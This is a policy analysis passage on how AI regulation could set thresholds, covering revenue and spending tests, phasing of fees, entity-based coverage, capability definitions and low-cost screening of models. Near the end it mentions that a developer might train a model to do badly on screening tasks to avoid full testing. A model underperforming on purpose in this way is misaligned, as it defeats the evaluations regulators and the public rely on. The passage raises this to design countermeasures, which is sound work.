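Few developers would hold back sales to stay under the revenue thresholds. If becoming a large developer costs $15 million over three years, a company that has spent $1 billion might prefer $49 million in revenue to $60 million, but one that expects $200 million would not give up $150 million to save $15 million. AI companies with a successful product tend to grow quickly, so few would stay long in the narrow revenue range where holding back sales is worthwhile.

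A company could also split itself up to stay below the thresholds. The July text should prevent this by adding affiliates' revenue and spending to the company's own, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". A literal reading might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The FDA's rule for drug fees covers direct control as well.

Researchers could look for avoidance by checking whether many models cluster just below 10^26 operations, as French companies cluster below 50 employees. Under the July text they would lack the data, because developers below the threshold report nothing. Requiring every developer above 10^25 operations to declare its total would cost almost nothing and would let researchers see any such cluster.

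### Phasing duties in

Lawmakers could reduce avoidance by making duties grow gradually with size. Suppose a company has spent $9.9 billion over 36 months, already has enough revenue to count as very large, and is considering another $200 million of research. Under the July text, the extra spending would make it very large, and it would have to pay $60 million for an IVO over the next three years, adding 30% to the cost of the research. If the charge instead rose evenly from zero at $5 billion of spending to $60 million at $15 billion, the same research would add only $1.2 million.

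Such a scale would help a fast-growing challenger, which would no longer face a sudden bill as it approached the leaders. Some disincentive would remain, because every extra dollar of research spending between $5 billion and $15 billion would carry a small charge.

Fees are easier to phase in than tests. A regulator can charge a company a tenth of the full fee, but a tenth of a biological weapons test would reveal little. Evaluators would have to run the full test and recover part of the cost from other developers. Regulators could instead phase in the frequency of assessments, for example every two years at first and every six months later. But models last about a year, so a two-year interval could leave whole generations untested.

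A law can also give companies time before their new duties apply. The July text gives a company 90 days after it becomes large or very large to meet its new duties. That is longer than Fable 5 spent in the lead. A one-year grace period would give a new company more time to find customers, but it could exempt the company's first product for most of the time it is on sale.

Phasing testing duties by company size protects new entrants well, but it does not address the risk of a dangerous model from a small developer, because small developers have the lightest duties.

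### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose choosing which companies to regulate by a feature of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering everything it does with advanced AI, however much computation went into a particular model.

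A threshold based on a company's total spending suits the way leading developers work. Some of the greatest dangers may come from models they use internally, from stolen weights, or from several systems working together, and a rule triggered by the release of a single model deals poorly with these. A company also can't avoid a spending threshold by training more efficiently. Cedar would be covered because of its $40 billion in spending, and so would Birch if lawmakers dropped the revenue test. At $5 million a year, the duties of a large developer would add 0.75% to Birch's spending.

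A spending threshold would protect entrants more reliably than a fixed compute threshold, because small companies would be exempt until they had raised a great deal of money, whatever happened to the price of computing. A start-up that spent $50,000 customising an open-weight model would be far below any sensible spending threshold, so it would be exempt.

The same feature creates the main gap. A company that spends $20 million on distillation could produce a model with dangerous abilities and not have to test it. This matters less if large developers always reach a dangerous ability first, because governments will then learn of it from those developers' tests before small developers catch up. Companies can use that time to repair vulnerable software, for example. Open-weight models were only about three or four months behind the best closed models in late 2026, so the time may be short.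 Large developers' tests also don't show whether a small developer has left its own model without safeguards.

A spending threshold would be hard to apply to foreign companies. American officials can compare a Chinese model's published weights with those of another model, but they may have no reliable figures for what the Chinese developer spent. They might be unable to prove, for example, whether Moonshot was above or below a $1 billion threshold.

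### Covering models by what they can do

A Senate bill from July 2026 defines the models it covers by their capabilities, with no figure for computation, revenue or spending. It covers a model or combination of models "that exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

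In principle, this definition covers every dangerous model and exempts harmless ones, even those from the largest developers. A distilled model would count if it were dangerous, and so would a small model that became dangerous when many copies worked together. The words "could be modified" extend the definition to open-weight models whose safeguards a user could remove.

Avoiding a capability threshold would also be less harmful than avoiding a compute threshold. A company can stay below 10^26 operations and still build a dangerous model, but to stay below a capability threshold it has to make its model less dangerous, as Moonshot did when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

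An entrant can't be sure whether its model must be tested until somebody has tested it. A company can calculate how many operations training will take before it spends any money, but it may not discover what the model can do until after training. The phrase "high levels of performance" is little help, and a large company can more easily pay lawyers to argue about what it means. Developers already face a similar uncertainty over voluntary reviews, because the NSA's threshold for them is classified.

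Pretraining loss might give developers more warning. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and developers already track it during training. Unlike computation, it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace their work using limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they can break into a computer.

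A cheaper solution is to screen models before testing them fully. Suppose that in one year 40 developers each submit a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A short automated test of hacking and biology might cost $50,000 per model, close to the roughly $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on automated tests. If four models go on to a $10 million set of tests, the total cost is $42 million, compared with $400 million for giving all 40 the full tests. Screening would add 0.5% to the costs of a start-up that has spent $10 million on development, while the full tests would double them.

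A developer might train its model to do badly on the screening tasks, so the evaluator would have to keep the tasks secret, change them often and run the full tests on some of the models that passed screening. The 10^25 threshold for screening would also need to fall as algorithms improved, which the July text would not allow. Lowering it would burden small companies much less than lowering the threshold for full testing, because the developer of a harmless model would usually spend no more than $50,000 and a few days.

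Screening doesn't resolve the case of a small developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. A $10 million testing bill could ruin the company, but an exemption would allow the release of a model the law was meant to examine. If lawmakers want the model tested and the company to remain a competitor, larger developers or taxpayers have to pay for the test.
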